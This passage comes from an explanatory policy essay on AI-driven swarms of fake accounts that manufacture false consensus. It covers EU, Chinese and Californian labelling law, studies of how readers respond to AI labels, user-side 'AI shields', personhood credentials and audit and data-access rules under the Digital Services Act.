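But Menczer also acknowledges that more skilled operators can use open-source models with the safeguards removed. A swarm does not need the best model to write a 40-word complaint about parking. Watermarking would therefore catch mostly careless or poorly equipped operators. It is still worth having if it places little burden on honest users, but it cannot be the main defence against adaptive swarms, and the *Science* policy forum does not present it as one.

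### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, who develop AI systems and release them or put them to use, to ensure that people know when they are interacting with AI and to put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes (realistic but artificial images, recordings or videos) and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

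Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). It is therefore too early to judge what the marks have achieved.

On paper, the Act forbids much of what an AI swarm does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI bots on social networks among the systems that must disclose that they are AI, and state that an AI agent must also disclose the person it is acting for. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law.

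If the tram contractor built its own agents, it would probably count as a provider. The fake parent would then have to tell the neighbourhood group that it was software working for the contractor, which would defeat its purpose. Breaking the rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

But a regulator has to find the contractor before it can impose a fine, and a missing disclosure does not help it do so. The law is useful once a detector, a journalist or a whistleblower has exposed the swarm, because it then makes getting caught more expensive, which is one of the aims of the *Science* policy forum.

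The duty to reveal an AI system may not cover some simpler influence operations. It does not apply if the contractor's staff ask a chatbot for 200 complaints and post them by hand, because readers are not interacting directly with AI. The staff might still have to disclose that AI wrote the text, because it concerns a public issue, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to Paul, Weiss, the reviewer must have relevant competence, and a quick spelling check is not enough.

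The disclosure duty also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, even if they post deepfakes on social media. This exemption reasonably protects ordinary users. The contractor could not claim it, but its accounts pose as people who can. A moderator who sees an undisclosed AI-written complaint from an apparent parent therefore has no reason to think that anyone has broken the law.

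Social media companies that only carry other people's content have no duty under Article 50 to label it. The European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the marks and help users detect AI content, and notes that other laws may require more. So even if a provider marks a video correctly, a platform could show it with no visible sign of the mark.

Article 50 also leaves a gap for open-weight models. It covers complete AI systems, including open-source ones, but not a model released on its own as a component. The Commission encourages developers of such models to build in marking but does not require it. The duty to mark falls on whoever turns the model into a working system, which in a covert operation is the operator.

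Commercial services are better covered. By September 2026, 95 organisations had signed the code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to a European Commission list (2026). The list did not include xAI, which develops the Grok model built into X. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show by other means that it does.

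### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, require more of platforms. AI services must add visible labels to many kinds of content and hidden labels to file metadata. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must then sort the content they carry into three groups.

- If a platform finds a hidden label, it must tell users that the content is AI-generated.
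- If it finds none but the poster has declared the use of AI, it must label the content as possibly AI-generated.
- If it has neither but detects other signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

This system does not depend entirely on the operator's honesty, because the platform must act if it suspects that content is AI-generated. But even a perfect label would show only how the content was made, so it would not distinguish the contractor's swarm from 500 residents who had used a chatbot. The rules also allow an AI service to supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep records of these cases for at least six months.

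California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires large AI providers, from 2 August 2026, to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them. It does not cover text, so it would not affect most of what a swarm posts. From 2027, the amended law also requires large platforms to show users any provenance information they find in a file.

The older law, in force since 2019, applies more directly to swarms. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. As in Europe, the law gives the authorities grounds to act against a swarm once somebody has identified it.

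### How readers respond to labels

A label can also fail to make a post less persuasive to readers who see it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author.

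The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the researchers found no evidence that the AI label changed this. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it, so doubt about the labels does not explain the result. An argument about whether colleges should pay student athletes, for example, may be just as convincing when the reader knows that AI wrote it. However, older participants reacted more negatively to messages labelled as AI-written than to messages labelled as human-written.

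Among participants who saw no label, 39 per cent thought a human had written the message, 31 per cent thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. Readers in a neighbourhood group have more reason to assume that a person is writing, because the account has a name, a face and a history.

Labelling some posts may also change how people see the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues studied this in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), using a "false" stamp on news headlines. (Two of them, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, later co-wrote the *Science* article.) In one experiment, more than 1,400 Americans said which headlines they would consider sharing.

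| False headlines | Share that participants would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| In a group that saw no stamps | 29.8% |
| Stamped as false | 16.1% |
| Left unstamped, in a group that saw stamps on others | 36.2% |

The stamps worked on the headlines that carried them, but made the unstamped false headlines more attractive. Some participants apparently assumed that a headline without a stamp had passed a check. This side effect disappeared when the researchers also stamped some true headlines as true, presumably because participants no longer made that assumption.

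The experiment tested warnings about falsehood, so the size of the effect could be quite different for AI labels, but the same reasoning might apply. If half the comments in a thread carried an AI label, readers could take the others for human. An operator whose model didn't mark its output would then gain credibility because other people followed the labelling rules.

AI labels can also make people distrust accurate content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports experiments in which nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain were shown headlines. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines and people's willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI system had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect.

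Participants seemed to assume that AI had done all the work without human supervision. If a tram supporter used a chatbot to polish her post, the label would be literally correct, but the same assumption could lead her neighbours to conclude that nobody actually held the opinion.

Labels made people trust headlines less but did not weaken policy arguments. The two experiments measured different things. Readers have to take a short headline largely on trust, whereas a longer argument gives reasons they can assess. Many of a swarm's posts would resemble headlines more than arguments. When the fake baker reports losing money the last time the street closed, the claim's credibility depends almost entirely on who is making it.

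### Would a label correct the false headcount?

None of these experiments tested a false majority, which is the main source of a swarm's influence. Even if an AI label didn't make an argument less persuasive, it could still help readers stop counting the author as a real person in their community.

Suppose 40 accounts in a local group oppose the tram, 30 run by the swarm and 10 by real residents, and 15 of the swarm's accounts carry AI labels. A reader who ignores labelled accounts counts 25 opponents instead of 40. That is closer to the true number, 10, but the 15 unlabelled fakes may look more trustworthy than before. If four of the real opponents used a chatbot and are labelled too, the reader may also ignore them and count 21. That is closer still to 10, but only because the reader has wrongly ignored four real people.

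Researchers could test whether people discount labelled accounts when judging what the majority thinks, or remember only that opposition seemed widespread. An experiment on synthetic consensus could put AI labels on none, half or all of the fake accounts, and compare these labels with warnings that certain accounts appear to work together.

A swarm warning has a clear advantage here over the label "AI helped to write this", which applies equally to the contractor's accounts and to the tram supporter who needed help with the language. The warning "This account appears to act together with 29 others" gives readers a reason to treat the 30 accounts as one voice, even if people write some of the swarm's posts by hand.

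### What an AI shield would do

The AI shields in the *Science* article are a way to deliver such warnings. Schroeder and colleagues describe the shields' functions only briefly, but one might work as follows.

1. The shield gives each post a score for how likely it is to come from a swarm. It does this on the user's own device, so the platform does not need to collect a record of how that person uses the tool.
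2. If the score is high, the post gets a label.
3. A short explanation appears beside it, such as "This account is four months old and has repeatedly changed topics on the same days as 29 others."
4. The user can leave such posts where they are, move them down the feed or hide them.
5. The shield sends anonymous feedback to a shared pool, which can give early warning of a new campaign.

Unlike a label, hiding or down-ranking posts removes fake supporters from view, so the reader does not have to remember to discount them. A shield could also group the 30 accounts into a single entry, which would correct the false headcount while keeping the posts available to read. However, a mistake by the detector would remove real neighbours from view.

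Local scoring is difficult because a detector has to compare many accounts, and a phone normally receives only the posts in its owner's feed. The platform would probably have to compare accounts centrally and send each device a regularly updated list of suspicious groups. The device could then check the feed against the list without reporting what it found. This would protect users' privacy, but they would have to trust the platform's list.

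Distributing the scores would also help attackers. The contractor could install the shield and see which of its own accounts carry a warning. It could learn in an afternoon what would otherwise take many suspensions to discover. A platform could limit this by giving broad categories instead of exact scores and by delaying updates, but the explanations would then be less informative and the warnings less timely.

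Parts of a shield already exist. Botometer let anyone look up a bot score for a Twitter account, although it failed to identify the fox8 bots. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets people subscribe to independent labelling services and choose whether each label hides a post, adds a warning or does nothing. A service that identified swarms could use this system without building a new app. No major platform appears to offer the complete tool proposed in the *Science* policy forum.

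There is also good evidence that a user-side tool can change a feed without the platform's help. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension for X that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility toward political opponents. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 volunteers, the extension moved those posts up or down in their feeds. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale. Recognising hostility in a single post is much easier than recognising coordination, so the experiment supports the shield's filtering but not its scores.

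A shield also protects only those who turn it on, and they are probably most likely to be people who already worry about manipulation. An undecided resident who has never heard of AI swarms would still see 40 opponents. But if the councillor who is about to withdraw the tram plan used a shield, she might first ask who the 500 angry residents were.

### How a swarm could poison the feedback

The shared pool is meant to defend against synthetic consensus by letting users benefit from one another's suspicions. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a swarm could corrupt the pool by using fake accounts to endorse the swarm's propaganda and falsely report legitimate opponents. The pool would then help produce synthetic consensus.

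Suppose 3,000 genuine shield users see a post by a real tram supporter, and 1 per cent of them mistakenly report it, making 30 reports. The contractor's 500 accounts install the shield and report the post too, bringing the total to 530, with more than nine in ten from the swarm. If the shield hides any post with over 100 reports, it will hide hers from real people who never suspected her. The same 500 accounts can also mark the fake parent as trustworthy, outvoting the few neighbours who have noticed something strange.

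A shield could give more weight to users whose past reports proved correct, as the researchers did in the DartPost experiment. But a swarm could earn a good record by reporting other operators' spam for months, then use that reputation against the tram supporter.

Another defence would be to look for coordination among the reports. If the same 500 accounts repeatedly report the same people, the system could count their reports as one. But members of the residents' association might also report an abusive post together after somebody shares it on their email list. The shield would need to distinguish their reports from an attack, which is the original detection problem.

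Keeping reporters anonymous makes coordinated reporting harder to detect. If the public pool contains only totals, outside researchers can see that a post received 530 reports but not that 500 came from the same group. Including a record of each user's reports would show this, but might also let a hostile government or employer identify the users. One compromise would be to give every reporter a lasting pseudonym, let vetted researchers study the patterns, and publish only totals that exclude reports from suspicious groups.

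The pool would be safest to use if reports could prompt an investigation but not automatically change a score. A sudden burst of 500 reports would then alert a reviewer to both the tram supporter's post and the accounts that reported it. This would slow the early-warning system and require paid staff, but false reports could no longer hide her post by themselves. The contractor would also have a reason to hesitate, since every false report would add to the evidence connecting its accounts.

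## Can an account prove that a person is behind it without naming the person?

Detectors and shields are meant to identify fake accounts that already exist. A platform could also make fake accounts harder to create. If every account required a different person, the tram contractor would have to find 500 people for its 500 invented residents, however convincing its software's posts were.

Schroeder and colleagues want governments to encourage passkeys, cryptographic attestations and reputation standards that work across services. These tools are useful, but none stops one person from running many accounts.

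### Passkeys, attestations and reputation

A passkey replaces a password with a secret key that stays on the user's device or in a password manager. When the user logs in, the website sends a random number, and the device signs it with the key after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. A valid signature shows that whoever is logging in controls the key. Because the user has no password to steal, passkeys make it harder to hijack a real resident's account. But the contractor can create 500 passkeys for 500 accounts and keep them all in one password manager.

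An attestation is a digitally signed statement in which an issuer vouches for something. For example, a university could attest that someone is a student, or a phone maker could attest that a phone is genuine. If a platform required an attestation from a phone maker, the contractor would have to pay for real phones, but the platform still wouldn't know how many people were using them.

A reputation standard lets a user carry a record of past behaviour from one service to another. In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) propose that people issue credentials to one another to record their real-world dealings. But the fake parent might earn an excellent reputation online through eight months of helpful posts, and the 500 fake residents could vouch for one another. The paper combines these credentials with a separate personhood credential,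 which would limit how many of the vouching accounts one operator could hold.

### One credential, a different name on every site

The idea of a personhood credential is older than the *Science* article. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can trace how that person uses it, even if the issuer and the websites share their records. Phone numbers and email addresses fail the first requirement because one person can easily collect many of them.

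Adler and colleagues do not recommend a particular design. In a simple one, the tram supporter could join a neighbourhood forum using a credential from the tax office.

1. She shows the tax office evidence that she is a real person, such as a passport, which she once had to obtain in person. The office checks that it has not given her a credential before.
2. Her phone creates a secret number, *s*, and the office signs it without seeing it. The signed secret is her credential.
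3. When she joins the forum, her phone combines *s* with the forum's name to calculate a pseudonym, *P* = *F*(*s*, forum). The function *F* always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can work backwards from *P* to *s*.
4. Her phone sends *P* with a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the forum that *P* comes from a secret that the tax office signed, without revealing the secret or the signature.
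5. The forum checks whether *P* already has an account. If she tries to open a second one, her phone can only produce the same *P*, and the forum refuses.

The formula uses a different name on a dating site, so her pseudonym there is different too. If the two sites compared their lists, they would find no match, and the tax office would not recognise either pseudonym. If the forum suspends her, it can also block *P*, so she cannot simply return with a new account.

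Adler and colleagues say AI cannot pass for a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography. The scheme relies on both limits, so it does not get weaker as AI writing improves. But it establishes only that a person opened the account. That person could hand the account to an AI agent the next day, and the credential would still be valid. Adler and colleagues accept this because one deceptive account does much less harm than thousands.

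### What was in use by late 2026

The EU's digital identity wallet is a phone app that will hold official documents such as identity cards and driving licences. Every member state must launch one by 24 December 2026, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In early December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the wallet will be optional. Governments could build personhood credentials on top of it, but a digital identity card does not by itself limit anyone to one account per website.

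World, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, already issues a biometric credential. Its Orb device photographs a person's irises so the company can check whether they have enrolled before. In October 2026, World launched versions of the credential for banks and AI agents, as Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

Social media platforms have mostly chosen lighter checks. In March 2026, Reddit announced that it would ask accounts with signs of automation to confirm that a human was present, using Face ID or a passkey. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail and is considering World's credential as an alternative. X added a similar check in October, which requires a suspected bot to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch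 ID. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users will soon be able to wave a hand at the camera instead.

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that Face ID "actually just proves there's a person there", according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*. This check would stop a swarm that had no human help. But unless the platform also limits how many accounts a person can verify, one of the contractor's employees could verify all 500 in less than three hours, at 20 seconds each. A platform could look for the same face in many selfie videos, but it cannot do this with Face ID, because the phone protects the user's privacy by keeping the face data and reporting only whether the scan matched.

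In July 2026, Meta launched a free "Facebook Verified" badge based on a video selfie. Babbs and Stewardson (2026), in *Meta's new "Facebook Verified" badge*, an analysis for the campaign group Clean Up The Internet, found no stated limit on how many accounts one face can verify and no mention of repeating the check. The check also appears to compare the selfie only with other pictures the user supplied. If so, an operator could use AI to generate both the selfie and the pictures.

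| Check | What it establishes | Could one person pass it for 500 accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Someone controls the key | Yes |
| Phone maker's attestation | The phone is genuine | Yes, with enough phones |
| Reputation record | The account has behaved well elsewhere | Yes, with enough patience |
| Face ID check on Reddit or X | A person was present | Probably, one account at a time |
| Facebook Verified | A video matches the user's other pictures | Possibly, as Meta states no limit |
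| Personhood credential | An issuer has checked the holder and issued only one | No, unless other people lend theirs |

### Ten thousand accounts, ten thousand people

Marcus and colleagues argue that proof of personhood would make it "mathematically difficult and financially ruinous" for one operator to run 10,000 accounts in secret. The operator would have to pay, deceive or hack 10,000 people, whereas today it needs only software.

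The number of people needed may be lower. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single institution controls who counts as a person, and they would let a website allow each credential holder a few accounts. If a platform accepted four issuers and allowed three accounts per credential, each person could open 12 accounts, and 834 people would be enough for the whole swarm. The same people could also open accounts on every other platform, because no platform can tell where else they have used their credentials.

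One experiment has tested how hard it is to recruit such people. Idena, a blockchain network launched in 2019, gave each verified person one account, one vote and a regular payment. Every one to three weeks, all members had to log in at the same time and solve six picture puzzles within two minutes, which made it very hard for anyone to maintain more than two or three accounts. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that bots failed to create fake accounts during the nearly three years studied.

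But some members became "puppeteers", who paid other people to solve the puzzles and hand over the secret keys to their accounts. By May 2022, 23 people or groups controlled about 40 per cent of all accounts, and just three controlled about 19 per cent. Nikulin is a founder of Idena and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure, which makes the finding more credible.

Payments of $2 to $14 a round, for about half an hour's work, were enough to attract people. Paying 500 people at those rates would cost the tram contractor $1,000 to $7,000 a round. An operator with 10,000 accounts would spend $20,000 to $140,000, which a government could afford.

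These sums may understate the cost on social media. Idena's puppeteers recovered their costs from the network's payments, whereas an operator on X would have to spend its own money. People might also charge more for a credential that they needed elsewhere. On a site that allows one account per person, they could supply a credential only if they had no account or gave theirs up. However, the contractor could hire people in any country whose credentials the forum accepted, because the credential does not reveal where its holder lives. A neighbourhood forum could prevent this by accepting only credentials that the city issues to residents.

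Keeping the scheme secret may be harder than paying for it. Suppose each recruit has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 61 per cent with 500 recruits, but about one in 22,000 with 10,000 recruits. By this measure, personhood checks would work much better against national campaigns than against a local one like the contractor's.

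### Real people with AI scripts

An operator could also ask real people to post from their own accounts. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cyborg propaganda", in which "identity is authentic, while articulation is synthetic". Schroeder, Marcus and several others who wrote the *Science* article also worked on that paper.

Suppose the contractor releases an app called Neighbours for Sensible Transport and uses small rewards to persuade 500 residents to install it. The contractor writes one instruction, such as "complain about the cost". A language model turns the instruction into 500 comments, one for each resident, in the style of that resident's past posts. The residents approve their comments with a couple of taps. The software then measures which comments did best and adjusts the next instruction.

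Each of these accounts would pass a personhood check, even one repeated every week, because a real and unique person owns the account and chose to post.

Parts of this system already exist. Kunst and colleagues cite an investigation into LogiVote, a platform that writes a different comment for each user to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Another company, Greenfly, advertises that it can "synchronize an army of advocates". Kunst and colleagues treat such advertising only as evidence of what companies offer, and they do not claim that any campaign has changed public opinion.

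It is harder to say what is wrong with the contractor's app than with its fake accounts, because the residents' association also asks real people to post and suggests the words. A credential cannot reveal whether the app's users oppose the tram or only wanted the rewards. If they oppose it, readers who count 500 opponents have the right number, although they may wrongly think that all 500 reached their view independently. If they only wanted the rewards, the number is as false as one that a swarm produced.

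Kunst and colleagues acknowledge that such tools could help people who find it hard to write persuasively, or small groups that would otherwise go unheard. They argue that the commercial versions do not serve this purpose, partly because users cannot see who is behind the instructions. They mainly propose regulating the companies that coordinate the posts, for instance by making them register as political action committees (US groups that raise and spend money on elections).

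Stricter personhood checks could make cyborg propaganda more attractive, since an operator who has to recruit people anyway might as well use their real accounts. But Kunst and colleagues point out that recruiting remains the expensive part, and that a company with an app and paying customers is much easier to find than a covert botnet.

### Who could lose out?

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. A platform that accepted only government credentials would exclude them. Adler and colleagues suggest that other issuers could rely on biometrics or on people vouching for one another, and that platforms should require credentials only for extra features. But each additional issuer gives an operator another place to get a credential, so adding issuers to include more people also loosens the limit on how many accounts one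 operator can hold.

Biometric schemes carry a different risk, because nobody can replace a stolen iris pattern as they would a password. World says that by default it stores a numerical code instead of the iris image. In its white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, the company expects that "determined actors" may fool the Orb. Some governments have restricted the company's data collection, although a few later lifted their restrictions. A personhood credential does not have to use biometrics. A tax office, for example, could issue one to everyone with a tax number.

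Dissidents and whistleblowers have the most to fear if such a system goes wrong. Marcus and colleagues reject requiring every user to give an identity card to a technology company. With a properly built anonymous credential, even the government that issued it could not discover what its holder had posted. But a hostile government could refuse its critics credentials, and readers might then dismiss the critics' posts because they came from unverified accounts. Websites could also still identify people by other means, such as their browsers.

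Even a secure system would fail dissidents who did not trust it, because they would stay silent. That trust may be hard to win. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports digital rights groups' warnings that the EU wallet's safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

Issuers could also create credentials for people who do not exist. A government that wanted its own swarm could issue 10,000 to itself, and the privacy protections would hide the fraud, since nobody could trace what those credentials had done. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits of issuers. An auditor could compare the number of credentials with the number of eligible people, but in a country of ten million, 10,000 extra credentials would be a discrepancy of only 0.1 per cent.

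### Anonymous posting, repeated checks and a limit on reach

Schroeder and colleagues suggest verified-yet-anonymous posting as a safeguard for people who cannot safely use their names. The cryptography for it exists, and using it would directly limit how many accounts each person can open. The harder problems are finding credential issuers that people trust and persuading platforms to accept the credentials.

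They also propose periodic re-verification to deal with hijacked accounts. If thefts happen at random times, a thief on average keeps an account for half the interval between checks. That means six months with yearly checks, or about two weeks with monthly ones. Frequent checks would be a nuisance for everyone, and Adler and colleagues worry that older people and others less comfortable with technology would struggle most. Repeated checks do little against hired accounts, because the owner can come back and pass the next one. Idena repeated its checks at least every three weeks, and the puppeteers paid people to keep turning up.

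Marcus and colleagues would require proof of personhood only for "high-reach interactions", a term they do not define. This would spare most ordinary users, but it would work poorly against swarms if the platform measures the reach of each post separately. If the rule covered posts with more than 10,000 views, the contractor's 500 accounts could each write one comment that 200 people see, for a total of 100,000 views, without needing a credential. A whistleblower would need one if a single post went viral.

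It would be better for the platform to let anyone post but include only verified accounts when it counts likes or decides which topics are trending. The whistleblower could then publish without a credential, and likes from verified accounts could still bring the post a large audience. The contractor's accounts would add nothing to the totals unless the contractor found people to verify them. People without credentials would lose some influence, though less than if the platform barred them from posting.

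This would not remove the 500 comments, and a councillor who scrolled through them might still withdraw the tram plan. The UK's Online Safety Act provides a partial remedy by requiring the largest platforms to offer identity verification and to let adults filter out users who have not verified. Ofcom, the regulator, was still consulting on the details in September 2026. Babbs and Stewardson fear that its draft guidance is so flexible that a check like Facebook's might satisfy much of it. If the filter accepted accounts with that badge, and one face could verify all 500 of the contractor's accounts, the councillor could turn on the filter and still see every comment.

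## What should platforms and AI companies have to disclose, and who would check it?

A platform has far more information about the tram contractor's 500 accounts than the residents who read their posts, including records of what software ran the accounts, which ones its detector flagged and what its moderators did next. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to share some of this information with outsiders. They also want AI companies to submit their models to standard tests of persuasion.

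### Why the authors distrust voluntary disclosure

Suppose the contractor's accounts write 500 comments and provoke 2,000 replies from real residents. The platform can show advertisements beside all 2,500. If it removes the swarm, it loses that traffic, and few residents will thank it, because they never knew the accounts were fake. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to act if bots start driving people away, but they think a platform would then look for the balance that keeps both engagement and stability high, instead of trying to remove every fake.

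Companies can withdraw what they offer voluntarily. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Twitter also left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in 2023. Some platforms have hinted at legal action against researchers and NGOs, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025).

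### How many accounts are bots?

With an audited figure for bot traffic, advertisers and the public would know roughly how much of a platform's activity is fake. Twitter used to tell investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5 per cent of its daily users. Elon Musk disputed this in 2022 while trying to back out of buying the company. Outsiders could not settle the argument, because Twitter's reviewers had relied on private data.

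The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires most platforms to publish their number of monthly EU users twice a year. Platforms may exclude bots from this count but don't have to.

Even an honest audit could miss a swarm. On the imaginary platform from an earlier section, 10,000 of 100 million accounts belong to swarms. A random sample of 10,000 accounts would contain one swarm account on average, with a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The auditor would also have to recognise any swarm account it did contain as a fake.

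In the tram city, 500 of the 50,000 accounts discussing local affairs belong to the contractor, so a sample of only 1,000 of those accounts would contain about ten of the contractor's. Figures for a particular community or topic would therefore be far more informative than one figure for the whole platform. Schroeder and colleagues do not say which kind they want.

### Who audits the detector?

The DSA is also the closest existing law to the policy forum's proposal for audited detection. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million users in the EU, of which there were about 25 by September 2026 (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). Every year, these companies must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, and consider how fake accounts and automation could add to them. They must then reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit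 and publish the results. But the law does not require them to run a coordination detector.

Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the latest published reports for *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* and caution that they do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. Some of the reports do contain useful admissions. The shopping site AliExpress, for example, acknowledged that generative AI had made fake reviews, a commercial form of synthetic consensus, increasingly hard to tell from real ones.

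Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) write in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that auditors have mostly checked procedures. They add that X received the only critical audit in the first round, then switched to another auditor. This is an obvious weakness of letting companies choose their auditors, although some auditors do continue to report failures. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row.

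A company can record a risk every year without fixing it. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk, often automatically (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had appeared, largely unchanged, in Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

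A useful audit of a swarm detector would measure its mistakes. The DSA already requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but a platform can choose a flattering one. Suppose it suspends 1,000 accounts as suspected swarm members, 50 of the owners appeal, and 40 win. The platform could report that it reversed only 4 per cent of its suspensions, even though 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded and nobody rechecked the other 950 accounts.

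An auditor could recheck a random sample of suspensions and report the errors separately for each community, since detectors can flag some political groups far more often than others. The auditor could also estimate how many swarm accounts the detector misses by running harmless test accounts and counting how many the detector catches.

### Two ways to get data in the EU

Independent researchers can look for swarms that a platform has missed or ignored. Article 40 of the DSA gives them two routes to data from very large services. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains both. Its publisher, Coimisiún na Meán, is Ireland's media regulator and supervises many of the companies that run these services because their EU headquarters are in Ireland.

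| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Available since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who may apply | Researchers who are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data, with or without a university post | Researchers at a research organisation who also pass a regulator's vetting |
| Through whom | The platform | A national regulator, which sends the platform a formal request |
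| Examples from the tram case | The fake parent's public posts, and the replies to them | The software behind the account, and moderators' decisions about it |

Researchers outside the EU can use either route, but both require the research to help people understand systemic risks in the EU. Studying a campaign to distort an election clearly qualifies, though studying a dispute over one city's tram might not.

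### The decision against X

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. One breach concerned the blue tick, which X presented as a sign of verification. Anyone could buy one without a meaningful check, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The tick cost $8 a month when Twitter relaunched it as a paid feature in 2022. At that price, the contractor could have made all 500 fake residents look verified for $4,000 a month.

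Another €40 million of the fine was for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) describe an application system that seemed designed to discourage researchers. X had only three employees assessing applications, all part-time, and its acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7 per cent. It steered rejected applicants toward paid access, and the data it gave approved researchers was equivalent to what anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

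X also took a narrow view of what counted as relevant research. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American researcher collecting posts about influence operations in several countries' elections. X would have objected that the researcher was outside the EU, that the project studied misuse by others rather than X's own systems, and that some of the posts had nothing to do with Europe. The Commission rejected all three arguments. This matters for research on swarms because investigators may not know at the start which countries a campaign targets.

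X has since promised to provide free access, process applications faster and stop banning eligible researchers from scraping (using software to copy public pages). The European Commission gave the company six months from July to carry this out, followed by an audit (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. It is too early to know whether access has improved.

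Like X, TikTok and Meta have come under scrutiny over researchers' access to public data, as described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

### What the research tools leave out

A platform could approve every researcher and still give them data in which a swarm is nearly invisible. Bekavac and Palmieri tested this during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They recorded everything Instagram and TikTok sent to controlled accounts, then looked for the same posts using Meta's and TikTok's official research tools.

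- **Small accounts:** Meta's tool leaves out accounts with too few followers, which excluded 49 per cent of the Instagram posts that the test accounts saw. The fox8 bots averaged 74 followers on Twitter, so a similar network on Instagram would probably be missing.
- **Removed posts:** Between 18 and 23 per cent of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts. Researchers therefore lose many of the examples they most need to study.
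- **Missing details:** TikTok's tool provides 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends with a post. The details that the two companies leave out include AI labels and signs that the platform had limited a post's spread.
- **Comments:** Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts could use them all. Much of a swarm's work would be in the comments.

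Researchers can check what an official tool omits only if they can also collect posts themselves. X's promise on scraping is valuable for this reason, but Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has agreed only to remove a contractual ban. It could still block the software researchers use.

### The first requests for private data

Some of the best evidence of a swarm is not public. Pote and colleagues detected campaigns better when they knew which app each account had posted through. X no longer shares this information, but a vetted researcher could now ask for it.

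The process is demanding. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) is an account by a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the EU's application portal opened in October 2025. Two members had already taken part in a data-access pilot project. After about 80 working days, the limit set by the rules, the Irish regulator told the team it had failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, the regulator found that the team had not sufficiently shown that it was independent of commercial interests or could keep the data secure.

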